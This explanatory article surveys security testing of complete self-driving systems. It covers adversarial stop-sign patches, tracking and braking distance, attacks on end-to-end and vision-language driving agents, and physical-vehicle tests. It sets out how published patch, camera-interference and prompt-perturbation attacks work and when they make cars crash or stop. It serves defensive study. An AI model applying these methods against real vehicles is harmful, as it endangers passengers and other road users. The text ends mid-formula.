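# Security testing of whole self-driving systems, with other road users as attackers

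## How a self-driving system works and what counts as attacking it

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and programs that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle. Security testing checks whether a hostile person could make it fail. At first, researchers mostly tested single parts of the software. In a typical experiment, they stick a printed pattern on a stop sign and count how often an image-recognition program misses the sign. But that program is one part among many, and a car can miss a sign in some camera images and still stop at the line. Researchers have therefore also tested complete vehicles, in simulation and on real roads. In some of these tests the attacker is another road user, such as a driver who cuts in or a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. The vehicle under test is called the ego vehicle. Any other road user in the test is called an actor, whether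 it follows a fixed script or reacts to what happens.

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out a six-level scale. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and stays fully responsible. At Level 4, driverless operation, the system is fully responsible within a limited service area and needs no human driver, according to *Levels of Automation*, a summary from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

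### From a stop sign to the brakes

Engineers have traditionally built driving software as a modular stack, a chain of separate programs for perception, tracking, prediction, planning and control. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) trace a stop sign through such a chain, which helps show where an error can grow or disappear.

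A camera on the moving car produces a stream of still images, called frames. The detector, a neural network, processes each frame separately and outputs a box around anything it recognises, with a label and a confidence score. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a sign 40 m away appears a quarter as wide as it does at 10 m. Detectors often miss a sign while it is far away and appears small, even when nobody has tampered with it.

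Since single frames are unreliable, a tracker joins the detections over time. It opens a record for an object (a track) only after the detector has found the object in several consecutive frames, and deletes it only after the detector has missed the object in several consecutive frames. Wang and colleagues take one pair of settings from Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, which opens a track after four frames and deletes it after six. Another pair, from a research paper, is four and forty. If the camera takes 20 frames a second, a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) covers about 4 m in six frames and 27 m in forty. Missing the sign in one frame, or in every second frame, does not delete an existing track under either pair of settings.

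At about this stage, the system also uses an estimate of the car's own position, called localisation, which many driverless systems compare with a detailed stored map. Waymo, the US robotaxi operator, treats its map as another input alongside the sensors. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that this frees the onboard computer to deal with whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. If someone hid a permanent sign from the cameras of a car built this way, the sign would presumably still be on the map.

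Prediction estimates where surrounding objects will be in the next few seconds and how fast they will be moving. It matters much more for a van approaching on a crossing road than for a stop sign, which doesn't move. Another driver's behaviour affects the software most directly at this stage.

The planner combines the tracked objects, their predicted movements, the car's position and the destination into a short-term trajectory, here one that ends at the stop line. The control module then translates the trajectory into commands for the steering wheel, accelerator and brakes, in the driverless design described in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021).

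The last link is mechanical. A car at speed *v* that brakes with constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Wang and colleagues use two decelerations, 3.4 m/s² for safe braking and 6.0 m/s² for the hardest the vehicle can manage. At 30 mph, those give stopping distances of about 26 m and 15 m. If the sign first enters the planner's inputs when the car is 10 m away, the car will cross the line even if every program works perfectly from then on. If the sign's track exists at 40 m and lasts, the car has ample room to stop. A detector error therefore prevents the stop only if it keeps the sign out of the planner's inputs until the car is too close to brake in time. Missed detections farther away may do no harm, and any that occur closer in are too late to change the outcome.

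### End-to-end models

An end-to-end system replaces much of this chain with one learned model that maps sensor input to a driving path or control commands. Developers adopt this design because information is lost between separate modules. Engineers may tune a detector for a score that has little to do with good planning, and a planner receives only the summary that earlier modules pass on. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, warn that "end-to-end" now covers very different designs. In the narrow sense, it means a network that turns camera images directly into steering. Many current systems keep internal stages for detection, mapping and prediction, but count as end-to-end because their developers train those stages together to improve the final driving plan.

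A model of the narrow kind doesn't have to contain a box labelled "stop sign" or a track that a tester could inspect. If the car drives through the stop sign, the tester sees a wrong path and has to work out the cause by other means. Waymo gives this opacity as its reason for rejecting pure end-to-end designs.

Industry has shifted quickly toward end-to-end designs. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of security research on the AI parts of driving systems, reported that industry used modular designs and that end-to-end models served only for demonstrations. By August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi were all developing networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo's design falls between the two. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a system that passes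 learned numerical summaries between its parts and can be trained as a whole, but also produces explicit lists of objects and road features. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed trajectory. An attack on such a vehicle would have to produce a bad trajectory that also passes this check, so results from simpler research models may not carry over.

### Attacks on a part and attacks on the whole

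*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the two definitions that matter most here. A model-level attack exploits weaknesses in a machine-learning model and causes that model to fail, for example by giving a wrong label, a delayed answer or an uncertain one. A system-level attack manipulates the vehicle's operating environment to cause a system-level failure, in which the vehicle's behaviour departs from its functional or safety requirements. Model-level attacks are more commonly called "component-level", a term that has the advantage of also covering parts that contain no learned model.

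System-level failures include more than crashes. A car fails a safety requirement if it runs a stop sign on an empty road or drifts out of its lane, and it fails a functional requirement if it stands still for ten minutes before an obstacle that does not exist. Shen and colleagues list this last outcome as a separate goal for attackers, since a stranded vehicle delays its passengers and can block the street.

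Shen and colleagues describe semantic gaps between the two kinds of attack. The first gap is from the world to the model. An attacker on a pavement can change only physical things, not pixels, for example by using an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a vision model report something that is absent or miss something that is present. The patch has to work through a real camera, at changing distances and in changing light. The second gap, which the stop sign illustrates, is from the model to the vehicle. Tracking, the map or the braking distance may prevent the model's error from having any effect.

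An attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the stated goal, so its meaning depends on whether the test is at the component level or the system level. In a component-level test, an attempt may be a single frame, and it succeeds if the sign in that frame goes undetected. Wang and colleagues also use a system-level measure, the share of runs in which the car crosses the stop line. Neither rate can replace the other. The same distinction applies to end-to-end models. A researcher who feeds recorded images to such a model and measures the error in its steering angle has tested only the model, even though the model does all the driving, because the wrong steering never moves a car.

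The taxonomy defines system-level attacks in terms of manipulating the environment, but it also includes attacks by malicious software inside the car. It excludes work that does not target a deep-learning component. If a driver provokes a collision while every model in the self-driving car works as designed, the attack meets the definition but falls outside the survey. This is a central case for attacks by other road users, so the definition is a better guide to the subject than the survey's list of papers.

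### What an attacker knows and controls

A threat model is the set of assumptions that security researchers make about an attacker, including how much the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker can observe only its inputs and outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial access, such as the code of some components, or a network's confidence scores but not its weights.

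Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues apply the terms white-box and black-box separately to the model and the system. An attacker may have a complete copy of a published detector but no information about the tracker, planner and brakes of the car that uses it. Such an attack is white-box for the model and black-box for the system. A white-box attack on a company's private model is much harder to arrange outside a laboratory, unless the model leaks or the attacker has a close substitute. Shen and colleagues call using a substitute a transfer attack. The attacker prepares the input against a model they have and relies on the target model making the same mistake.

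The other half of a threat model is what the attacker can control. The attacker may change an object's surface, shape or position. They may also interfere with a sensor signal, for example by firing a laser at a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light pulses) so that it detects points where there is nothing, or by broadcasting false satellite-positioning signals. Attacks from inside the system require more access than attacks from the street. They include using malicious software to change a model's input during driving and planting bad examples in the data from which the model learns.

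An attacker can also act as another road user, an approach that fits awkwardly into these lists. Shen and colleagues' review lists three physical-world methods, based on the texture, shape and position of objects, but has no category for how an actor moves over time. A driver can influence a nearby car using only his own vehicle and whatever he learns by watching how the other car responds. He does not need a printed pattern, a laser or a copy of the software. Even if the cameras detect him correctly, the system may fail to predict what he will do, plan a suitable response or leave enough distance to brake. His vehicle's acceleration and grip limit what he can do, as does the fact that he is usually inside it during a collision.

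### Chance events and opponents

Safety testing and security testing often use the same simulators and look for the same crashes. In safety testing, dangerous situations arise by chance, from low sun, a worn sign or an inattentive driver, whereas in security testing an opponent chooses them because they are bad for the ego vehicle. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues therefore class tests in bad weather as functional testing, not as attacks.

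Suppose that some combination of positions and speeds makes a planner fail, and that it occurs by accident once in ten million approaches to a junction. A safety engineer can reasonably give it little weight. But if a hostile driver can produce the combination at will, the danger depends on how many people would want to do this and how reliably they could, rather than on the accidental rate.

An attacker also adapts to defences. If a developer adds a check that compares the camera's output with the map, a safety tester can rerun the old cases and record the improvement, but a security tester must assume that the attacker will learn of the check and look for a way round it. Shen and colleagues call this an adaptive attack, and usually assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the defence. Checking a defence only against the attack it was designed to stop is a weak test.

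Zhong and colleagues object to the whole approach because most of the time no such attacker exists. This is a fair point about how often attacks happen, and a reason not to read an attack success rate as a crash rate, but it applies less to the question of what an attacker could do if one appeared. It is also a mistake to let the simulated attacker do anything at all. A simulated truck that rams a stationary car at full speed will cause a collision every time, so the result can't be used to judge the car's software. A useful security test therefore limits what the attacker may know and do, and leaves the ego vehicle some way to avoid the failure.

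In practice the border between attacks and other tests is blurred. The survey by Zhong and colleagues excludes attacks, but it includes many programs that search for movements of other vehicles that end in a crash. Whether such a search counts as an attack depends on whether a person could carry out the movement on purpose, and whether the test assumes that person has a realistic amount of knowledge.

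### Scenarios and closed-loop simulation

The unit of such testing is the scenario, a description of how a traffic situation unfolds over time. Zhong and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "the ego vehicle approaches a junction while a cyclist crosses." A logical scenario gives ranges of values, such as an ego speed between 10 and 20 m/s. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as an ego speed of 15 m/s, so a computer can run it. An automated search typically starts from the ranges and tries many concrete scenarios.

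Zhong and colleagues also sort the contents of a scenario into five layers: the road itself, its signs and signals, temporary changes such as roadworks, movable objects and their manoeuvres, and the weather and light. A patch on a stop sign changes the second layer. A hostile driver or pedestrian belongs to the fourth, and scripting one means writing down where that actor goes and when, or letting a program choose.

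The kind of test determines how the ego vehicle and the actors affect each other. In an open-loop test, the software receives recorded data, and its output doesn't change the data that follows. Such tests need few resources and are repeatable, but according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle's actions change what it senses next. If it brakes, the sign grows more slowly in the image, and the tracker and planner use the new view.

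Even when a test runs the ego vehicle in a closed loop, the other actors may not respond to it. The benchmark *DriveE2E* (2025) generates new sensor data as the ego vehicle moves but sends the other vehicles along recorded paths. In a security test, a scripted attacker who cuts in at a fixed moment may miss if the ego vehicle slows down, whereas a reacting attacker can adjust. A low success rate with fixed scripts may therefore reflect the limits of the script more than the security of the car. However, the program that controls reacting actors may make them behave in ways that no human driver would.

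Much of the research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues introduced in *CARLA* (2017) for developing and testing urban driving software. It draws streets, vehicles, pedestrians and weather, and computes what cameras, lidars and radars on the ego vehicle would record. It also supplies the ground truth, the exact position of everything in the scene, so that a tester can check a detector's output against it. CARLA's current documentation describes version 1.0, which has tools for scripting traffic and connections for complete driving stacks. Both the simulator and the driving software have changed a good deal since 2017, so the version matters when reading older studies.

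Zhong and colleagues call a test software-in-the-loop if everything in it is simulated, and hardware-in-the-loop if it adds some physical equipment. Real-world tests remove doubt about whether simulated camera images and tyres resemble real ones, but they cost far more, and testers cannot responsibly repeat a near-collision with a live pedestrian a thousand times.

Many testers use time to collision to judge how close a run came to a crash. A regulation on emergency braking systems defines it, in *Article 2 Definitions*, as the distance between the vehicle and its target divided by their relative speed at a given instant. If a car is 20 m from a stationary obstacle and approaching at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 2 s. The car has less time than that to start braking, because it needs some of the distance to stop. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs 8.3 m, so it must begin within about 1.2 s. If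 it brakes more gently, at 3.4 m/s², it must begin within about half a second.

Time to collision is calculated as if both vehicles will hold their current speeds, and a hostile driver can break that assumption. A car following 2 m behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, because the gap is not closing. If the driver in front brakes hard, the value falls to a fraction of a second almost at once. A high value is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a low one is good evidence of danger. Some automated searches instead use a robustness value, which measures how far the vehicle is from breaking a formal safety rule.

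## Simulator comparisons: does fooling a detector make the car fail?

Few researchers who attacked the models inside self-driving vehicles also checked whether the vehicle itself failed. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched three scientific databases for work published between January 2017 and January 2024, and kept 21 of the 9,748 papers they retrieved.

Those two numbers make whole-system testing look rarer than it was, because the search terms were broad. A paper matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained words for "autonomous", "vehicle" and "attack", which would also let in work on radio links or in-car networks. The reviewers cut the list to 1,125 by journal and conference, then to 30 by title and abstract, and brought it back up to 50 by following citations. They then read those 50 in full and discarded 29. Some papers covered attacks on a sensor but not on a learned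 model. Others tested only on recorded data, or on road signs filmed from a car with a human driver. A few ran a self-driving vehicle but reported only the model's errors, not what the vehicle did.

Of the 21 that remained, 18 dealt with cars and three with drones, and most used simulators. Thirteen attacked perception, seven attacked end-to-end models, and one attacked a model that makes driving decisions in congested traffic. None attacked localisation or control. The attackers placed patterns on road surfaces, billboards and the back of a truck, 3D-printed a traffic cone, painted dots on the road, projected images of people, and shone lasers at cameras and lidars. They also installed malicious software and tampered with training data.

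In this collection, other road users mostly just carry the means of attack, such as a pattern displayed on a truck ahead or a laser in a nearby car. Only one paper describes an attacker whose driving triggers the failure. When the attacker's car reaches a certain combination of speed and position, the victim accelerates or brakes wrongly and hits the vehicle in front. That attack worked because the attackers had already planted the trigger in the victim's training data. Attacks that work through driving are rare here partly because the review included only attacks on learned components.

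Most of these attacks assumed white-box access to the model and black-box access to the system. Only four papers assumed black-box access to the model. In twelve papers, the attacker stayed outside the vehicle and changed its surroundings or interfered with its sensors. In most of the others, the attacker had to get inside the software, either during driving or training. The papers often did not state these assumptions, so Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues had to infer them from the description of the method.

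The reviewers also traced how model errors led to vehicle failures. Wrong steering predictions usually took the vehicle off its path, and sometimes into a wall. When a detector missed an object or reported a false one, the vehicle crashed or changed speed abruptly. Misread traffic lights and bad decisions led to ignored signals and collisions with other vehicles. Only one paper reported a collision with a pedestrian. In some papers the attacker chose a model error to produce a particular failure, while in others the attacker caused whatever error was easiest and observed what the vehicle did.

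The collection includes only papers that reported what happened to the vehicle, and researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work. The 21 papers therefore can't show how often a successful attack on a model leaves the vehicle unharmed. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found little research on that question.

### Stop signs that fooled detectors and did not fool the car

Wang and colleagues made the comparison directly, using three published methods of hiding a stop sign from a detector, all of which add a printed pattern to the sign. They tested five pairings of attack and detector, covering four detectors: versions 2, 3 and 5 of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, and the slower Faster R-CNN.

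None of the original researchers could supply their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt two of the methods and used sign images from the creators of the third. One rebuilt attack, tested under its original conditions, succeeded 61.0% of the time, compared with the 63.5% its inventors had reported. Wang and colleagues then printed full-size signs, stood them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from the driving lane, at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. For each of nine distance bands, they calculated the share of frames in which the detector found the sign, basing each share on at least 400 frames.

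The driving took place in the SVL simulator. The simulated car had a standard tracker, a lane-following planner from Baidu's Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot, a commercially used driver-assistance program. The researchers used the sign's exact position from the simulator as the detection, rather than running the detector on simulated images. They deleted this detection at random, as often as the real detector had missed the real sign at that distance. This statistical model avoids the objection that simulated images look unlike real ones, but it has a drawback discussed below.

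The five attacks succeeded in 71.2%, 53.3%, 53.1%, 41.0% and 5.2% of cases at the component level, but none succeeded at the system level. Wang and colleagues ran each pairing ten times from different starting positions at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and reported no run in which the car crossed the stop line.

The detection rates by distance show why. For two of the detectors, the table gives the share of frames in which each detected a plain sign and the share in which it detected an attacked one.

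| Distance to sign | YOLO v2, plain | YOLO v2, attacked | YOLO v5, plain | YOLO v5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 91.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |
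| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% for YOLO v2 is the average miss rate over the nine bands. But YOLO v2 cannot detect any stop sign beyond 20 m, and the five bands past that distance count as successes for the attacker. By the same calculation, a plain sign with no pattern would have an average miss rate of 66.4%. The attack added about five percentage points, nearly all from the last 10 m, where a car at 25 mph could no longer stop. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the plain one.

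The attack on YOLO v5 had a larger effect, raising the average miss rate from 26% to 41%, but almost entirely when the car was more than 20 m from the sign. A car at 35 mph needs about 20 m to stop when braking as hard as it can, at 6.0 m/s². By the time the car had to brake, the detector was finding the attacked sign in nearly every frame.

### Why a few missed frames are not enough

Wang and colleagues explain why the attacks on YOLO v3 failed at 30 mph. Hard braking from that speed takes about 15 m, so an attack succeeds only if the tracker has lost the sign, and not found it again, by the time the car is 15 m away. Between 20 and 15 m from the sign, one attack cut the detection rate only from 100% to 90.4%.

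A miss rate of 9.6% is far too low to make a tracker drop an object. Autoware, an open-source driving system, deletes a track after five consecutive misses. If misses are independent between frames, the probability of five in a row is 0.096⁵, or about 8 in a million. Apollo requires six, for which the probability is below one in a million. At 20 frames a second, the car crosses this band in about seven frames, so the attacker gets only two or three chances at a long enough streak.

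Losing the track farther out gains the attacker little, even though the detector misses the sign much more often there. Between 20 and 25 m it missed the sign in 61.8% of frames, so the probability of five misses in a row is about 9%. But Autoware opens a new track after three consecutive detections, and in the next closer band the detection rate is 90.4%, so the first three frames are enough to open one about 74% of the time. The car then tracks the sign again while it can still stop.

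An average over all distances does not show this difference between the bands. Some production cars are even harder to fool this way because they keep a sign in memory once they have detected it.

The independence assumption holds in the simulation, where the program deletes each detection at random. It is less reliable on a road, where misses tend to come in bursts because glare, a shadow or an awkward viewing angle lasts for many frames. In a band with 400 filmed frames, a miss rate of 9.6% means about 38 missed frames. If those were scattered, no tracker would lose the sign, but if they were consecutive, both Apollo's and Autoware's would. The simulation used only the detection rate, which is the same in both cases, so its cars may have been somewhat better protected than real ones with the same detector.

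### How far the zero result reaches

The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. In a further test at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues kept the attack on YOLO v5 unchanged but had the car brake more gently, at 3.4 m/s². The car now crossed the line in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. At that deceleration it needs 36 m to stop, so it has to detect the sign at a distance where the attack works well.

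Some of those violations might have happened without the attack. YOLO v5 found the plain sign in only 52% of frames between 30 and 35 m, and in 25% of frames between 35 and 40 m. Wang and colleagues compare the original attack with their own under gentle braking, but they give no violation rate for a plain sign. A similar problem affects the older detectors. When the researchers evaluated their own attack, they kept only settings in which the car always stopped for a plain sign, which excluded YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. The evidence that a working system withstands the older attacks is therefore strongest for YOLO v5, though ten runs per setting are too few to rule out an occasional failure.

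The reassurance is limited further because, when Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to take the whole vehicle into account, the average violation rate rose from zero to around 70%. The rate ranged from 10% for one detector at 25 mph to 100% in several other settings. The average component-level success rate rose by only about a third. Component-level success was therefore a poor guide to violations, both here and with the original attacks, where a success rate of 71% came with no violations.

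An older attack with a patterned T-shirt led the simulated car to hit a pedestrian in about 47% of runs, so the zero result does not extend to every object either. The redesigned attacks assume white-box access to the detector, and the researchers did not try them on a physical self-driving car. They leave commercial systems such as Tesla's to later work. The experiment shows that tracking and braking distance can compensate for many detector errors in a modular stack, and that an attacker who knows this can design attacks to overcome it.

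### Checks outside the model in end-to-end agents

An end-to-end model may have no tracker to keep a sign in memory through missed frames, so only another part of the system could stop a wrong output from moving the car. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such parts can block false steering but do much less against false braking.

The clearest evidence comes from Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*. They used the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition that scores research teams' complete driving programs, called agents, in the same simulator. They picked three open-source agents from 2021 and 2022, TCP, NEAT and Rails, and did not change their code. NEAT and TCP predict waypoints, a short list of points the car should pass through. A PID controller then converts these into steering and throttle, using a standard formula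 based on the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Rails predicts the driving commands directly.

The attacker in this study has only a full copy of the model that processes camera images. They can put one printed pattern in a public place and cannot change it afterwards. Without an attack, all three agents drove both test scenes, a straight road and a right turn, with no infractions.

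Wong and colleagues first tried to make the cars stop for no reason. All three stood still in front of the pattern and failed to complete their routes. The researchers ran the test on TCP three times with the same result, while a patch of random noise had no effect. They simplified the test in the attacker's favour by switching off the simulator's lighting on the patch, so sun and shade did not change its colours.

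They then tried to steer the cars out of their lanes. At first every attempt failed, even though the patterns changed the models' predictions. On the straight road, TCP's model predicted a move left towards the oncoming lane, but the agent sent no command to turn the wheels left. NEAT's model predicted a weaker right turn than the road required, but the car took the turn as usual.

To find out what had protected the cars, the researchers removed parts of the agents. Both agents contain a rule that compares the predicted direction with the next point on the planned route, which the agent gets from satellite positioning. If the two differ too much, the agent steers towards the route point and ignores the model. With that rule disabled, the pattern pushed TCP out of its lane. NEAT still took the turn, probably because its PID controller damped the change. The researchers also bypassed the model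 and fed in a constant left turn. The cars left their lanes only when the rules were disabled.

This experiment is stronger than a simple comparison of agents because it changes one part at a time. It also suggests why making the car stop was so much easier than making it steer wrongly. A false turn contradicts the planned route, which includes the direction of travel. But the route doesn't show whether the road ahead is clear, so these agents had no independent information to reject a false stop, and their rules didn't hinder an attacker who only wanted to strand the vehicle.

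The protection against steering attacks has limits too. Wong and colleagues calculate that the route rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, but it may not be enough in many others. The rule also depends on correct satellite positioning, which their attacker cannot alter but another attacker might. Wong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which rules of this kind caused driving errors when there was no attack.

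Their result is a reason for caution about attacks scored on recorded video. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) had white-box access to three end-to-end driving models and altered the images from 14 driving videos. The models' steering predictions shifted by 3.5° to 29° on average, and their speed predictions by 11 to 22 km/h. Errors that large would be dangerous in a moving car, but the test did not use the predictions to drive one.

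### When the whole camera image is corrupted

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), also using CARLA, tested camera interference that can affect the whole image, whereas a printed pattern affects one part of the scene. It simulated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser, the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference can produce, and digital changes that fill an image with false objects. The attacker could not query the driving agent and had no access to its internals. The two agents tested, Transfuser and Interfuser, combine cameras with lidar, and the attacks did not alter the lidar data.

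The researchers measured the Leaderboard's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. A collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so a car that finishes its route after two such collisions scores 36. Running a red light multiplies the score by 0.7. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 on the 1,130 m test route. Interfuser committed no infractions but scored 74.24 because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

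Continuous blur caused both Transfuser and Interfuser to fail, even though their lidar was intact. Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and scored 0.13. Interfuser had two collisions, ran one red light, completed 9% of the route and scored 1.47. When the blur affected only one frame in eleven, or about two a second, Transfuser still had two collisions, while Interfuser finished the route but ran one red light.

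Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's better overall performance to its safety controller, a final stage that restricts the commands the agent may send. This is plausible, and it would fit what happened to the steering attacks on TCP. But the two agents differ in other ways, and nobody tested Interfuser with the controller switched off. The controller's caution also has a drawback, since Interfuser failed to finish its route even without an attack.

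The results for the weaker forms of interference are hard to interpret. With coloured strips of medium severity, Transfuser scored 70 when every frame was affected, 100 when every fourth was, and 22 when only every eleventh was. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the nine tests with strips, well above its score without any attack. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a strip covers something important. Random variation in the traffic is another likely cause. All the tests used one route, most of the scores match what a single run would produce, and one collision lowers such a score from 100 to 60. The collapse under continuous blur is far too large to be chance, but the data aren't enough to rank the milder attacks.

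The same researchers built a program to detect the interference by comparing the three cameras' images with one another and each frame with the one before. It classified all 4,450 test cases correctly, but it had been trained on the same three kinds of interference, and the attacker did not know about the detector. The researchers left what the car should do after an alarm for future work.

### Models that read and write text

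Some recent driving systems use vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text that can describe a scene, recommend an action and give a reason. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three such systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In one CARLA scene, a car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing at 30 km/h and passes a bus shelter with a patterned advertisement. In the other, a car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier and passes a patterned billboard.

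The attacker has only black-box access, but even that is a lot to assume, since each pattern took about 6,000 queries. A company that kept its model inside its cars would not let an attacker make that many.

The models recommended the attacker's chosen action, such as accelerating towards the crossing or turning into the barrier, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without the pattern, they gave an inappropriate recommendation in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. The attack worked best between 10 and 25 m. A car at 30 km/h needs about 10 m to stop gently, so at the crossing the errors came at about the distance where the car must start braking, which is where the older stop-sign attacks had failed.

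The models also kept giving the unsafe answer, on average for six to eight consecutive frames, half a second apart. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a filter requiring several frames to agree would not help, although they did not test one. In the highway scene, the billboard becomes visible at about 80 m, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds, enough for only seven frames at that spacing. LeapVAD's average streak was 7.8 frames, so either the car slowed down or the intervals were not as described.

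The patterns affected the models' descriptions as well as their advice. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of frames without the pattern and in 21% with it. LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames with the pattern, but it gave the unsafe recommendation in 68% of frames on the crossing. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so LeapVAD must have both mentioned the pedestrian and recommended driving on in at least 16% of the frames. However, the researchers counted mentions by searching for keywords, which could also count the sentence "there is no pedestrian".

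Fernandez and colleagues call their experiments closed-loop, but they report the models' recommendations and give no number of collisions, barrier strikes or failures to brake. Their success rate is therefore closer to a component-level result, even though the component makes the driving decision. TCP's model also output a decision to turn left, but the car drove straight on. No one has tested whether a route rule, a lidar or an emergency brake would have overridden these three models.

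*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) did let the attacked models drive. It tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, which take camera video and a text prompt and produce a short piece of reasoning and a path for the car. The attacker can't see inside the model and changes only the prompt's spelling, capitalisation and word forms, leaving its meaning and the camera images intact. Poor speech recognition could introduce such errors by accident if a car relied on it, but a deliberate attacker would need access to the text channel, which another driver or a pedestrian would not normally have.

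In 50 simulated drives, the attack succeeded in 72% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. The 72% is close to the 71.2% for YOLO v2, but the two figures measure different things. A drive counted as a success if, for some stretch of time, the car strayed farther from the recorded human path than it had in an unattacked run, by more than a set threshold, even if it did not hit anything or leave its lane.

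Randomness in the simulator weakens that measure, because two unattacked runs of the same scene can also differ. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the deviation in the unattacked run to allow for this, but subtracting one variable run from another does not remove the variation. Scoring a second unattacked run as if it were an attack would show how often runs cross the threshold by chance.

The effect on safety was much smaller than one would expect from the success rates. When Alpamayo 1 was driving, the attack caused about three or four additional collisions across the 50 drives, or 6% to 8% of drives. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even without an attack, and some corrupted prompts made it do so less often. Deviation from the path also did not reliably predict failures. In the six drives examined in which Alpamayo 1 left the road, the car had never met the researchers' criterion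 for a successful attack on its path in the moments beforehand. It had met the criterion before two of the four collisions examined.

The models' written reasoning is little help in spotting the problem, because changes in the reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the path. A car could give a sensible explanation and drive badly, or the reverse. Clearly worded malicious instructions had almost no effect on the path, which suggests that the models make little use of the prompt's content. In a test on recorded data, simple rules that restored normal spelling and formatting cut the success rate of attacks on Alpamayo 1's reasoning from 84% to 43%. The attacker had up to 100 attempts at each case but did not try to get around the rules.

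## Tests on physical vehicles

Simulator studies mostly use driving software that researchers can download and inspect. The software in a car on sale is closed, so an outsider can only put something in front of the camera and watch what the car does. Researchers did this with four vehicle models in a study presented in 2025 at NDSS, a computer-security conference. They tested traffic-sign recognition, a driver-assistance function that reads signs through a camera and typically shows them on the dashboard. They tried 30 combinations of attack and vehicle function, using attacks from earlier academic papers.

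In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Some attacks, however, worked 100% of the time against certain functions. These figures are consistent if the attack succeeded in every run of the other two combinations, since 2/30 is 6.67%. In that case, the average understates the risk to owners of a vulnerable car, who face an attack that works reliably. The average is more relevant to an attacker who targets any passing car, but four models are too few to estimate a rate for all cars on the road.

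Part of the drop is probably because the inventors of these attacks had mostly computed their patterns against research models, and a pattern can depend heavily on the model it was made for. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an older pattern that makes a detector report a stop sign that isn't there. It fooled the detector it was designed for in 98.6% of test images, but seven other detectors in only about 5% on average.

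### Sign memory

The NDSS researchers suggest another major factor, which they call spatial memorization. Many commercial systems remember a sign once they have recognised it, and keep treating it as present even if the camera later fails to detect it. This makes sense because signs do not move and a passing lorry may hide one for a second or two. The tracker in Wang and colleagues' simulated car, by contrast, could drop a sign after enough consecutive misses.

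Remembering detected signs makes a real sign harder to hide, because the attacker has to defeat the detector at every moment when it could recognise the sign, since a single detection stores it. It also makes a false sign easier to plant, because the attacker has to fool the detector only once.

Suppose the approach to the sign contains *n* such moments, and that what happens at one doesn't affect the others. If a hiding attack works at moment *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, it works for the whole approach with probability

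*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

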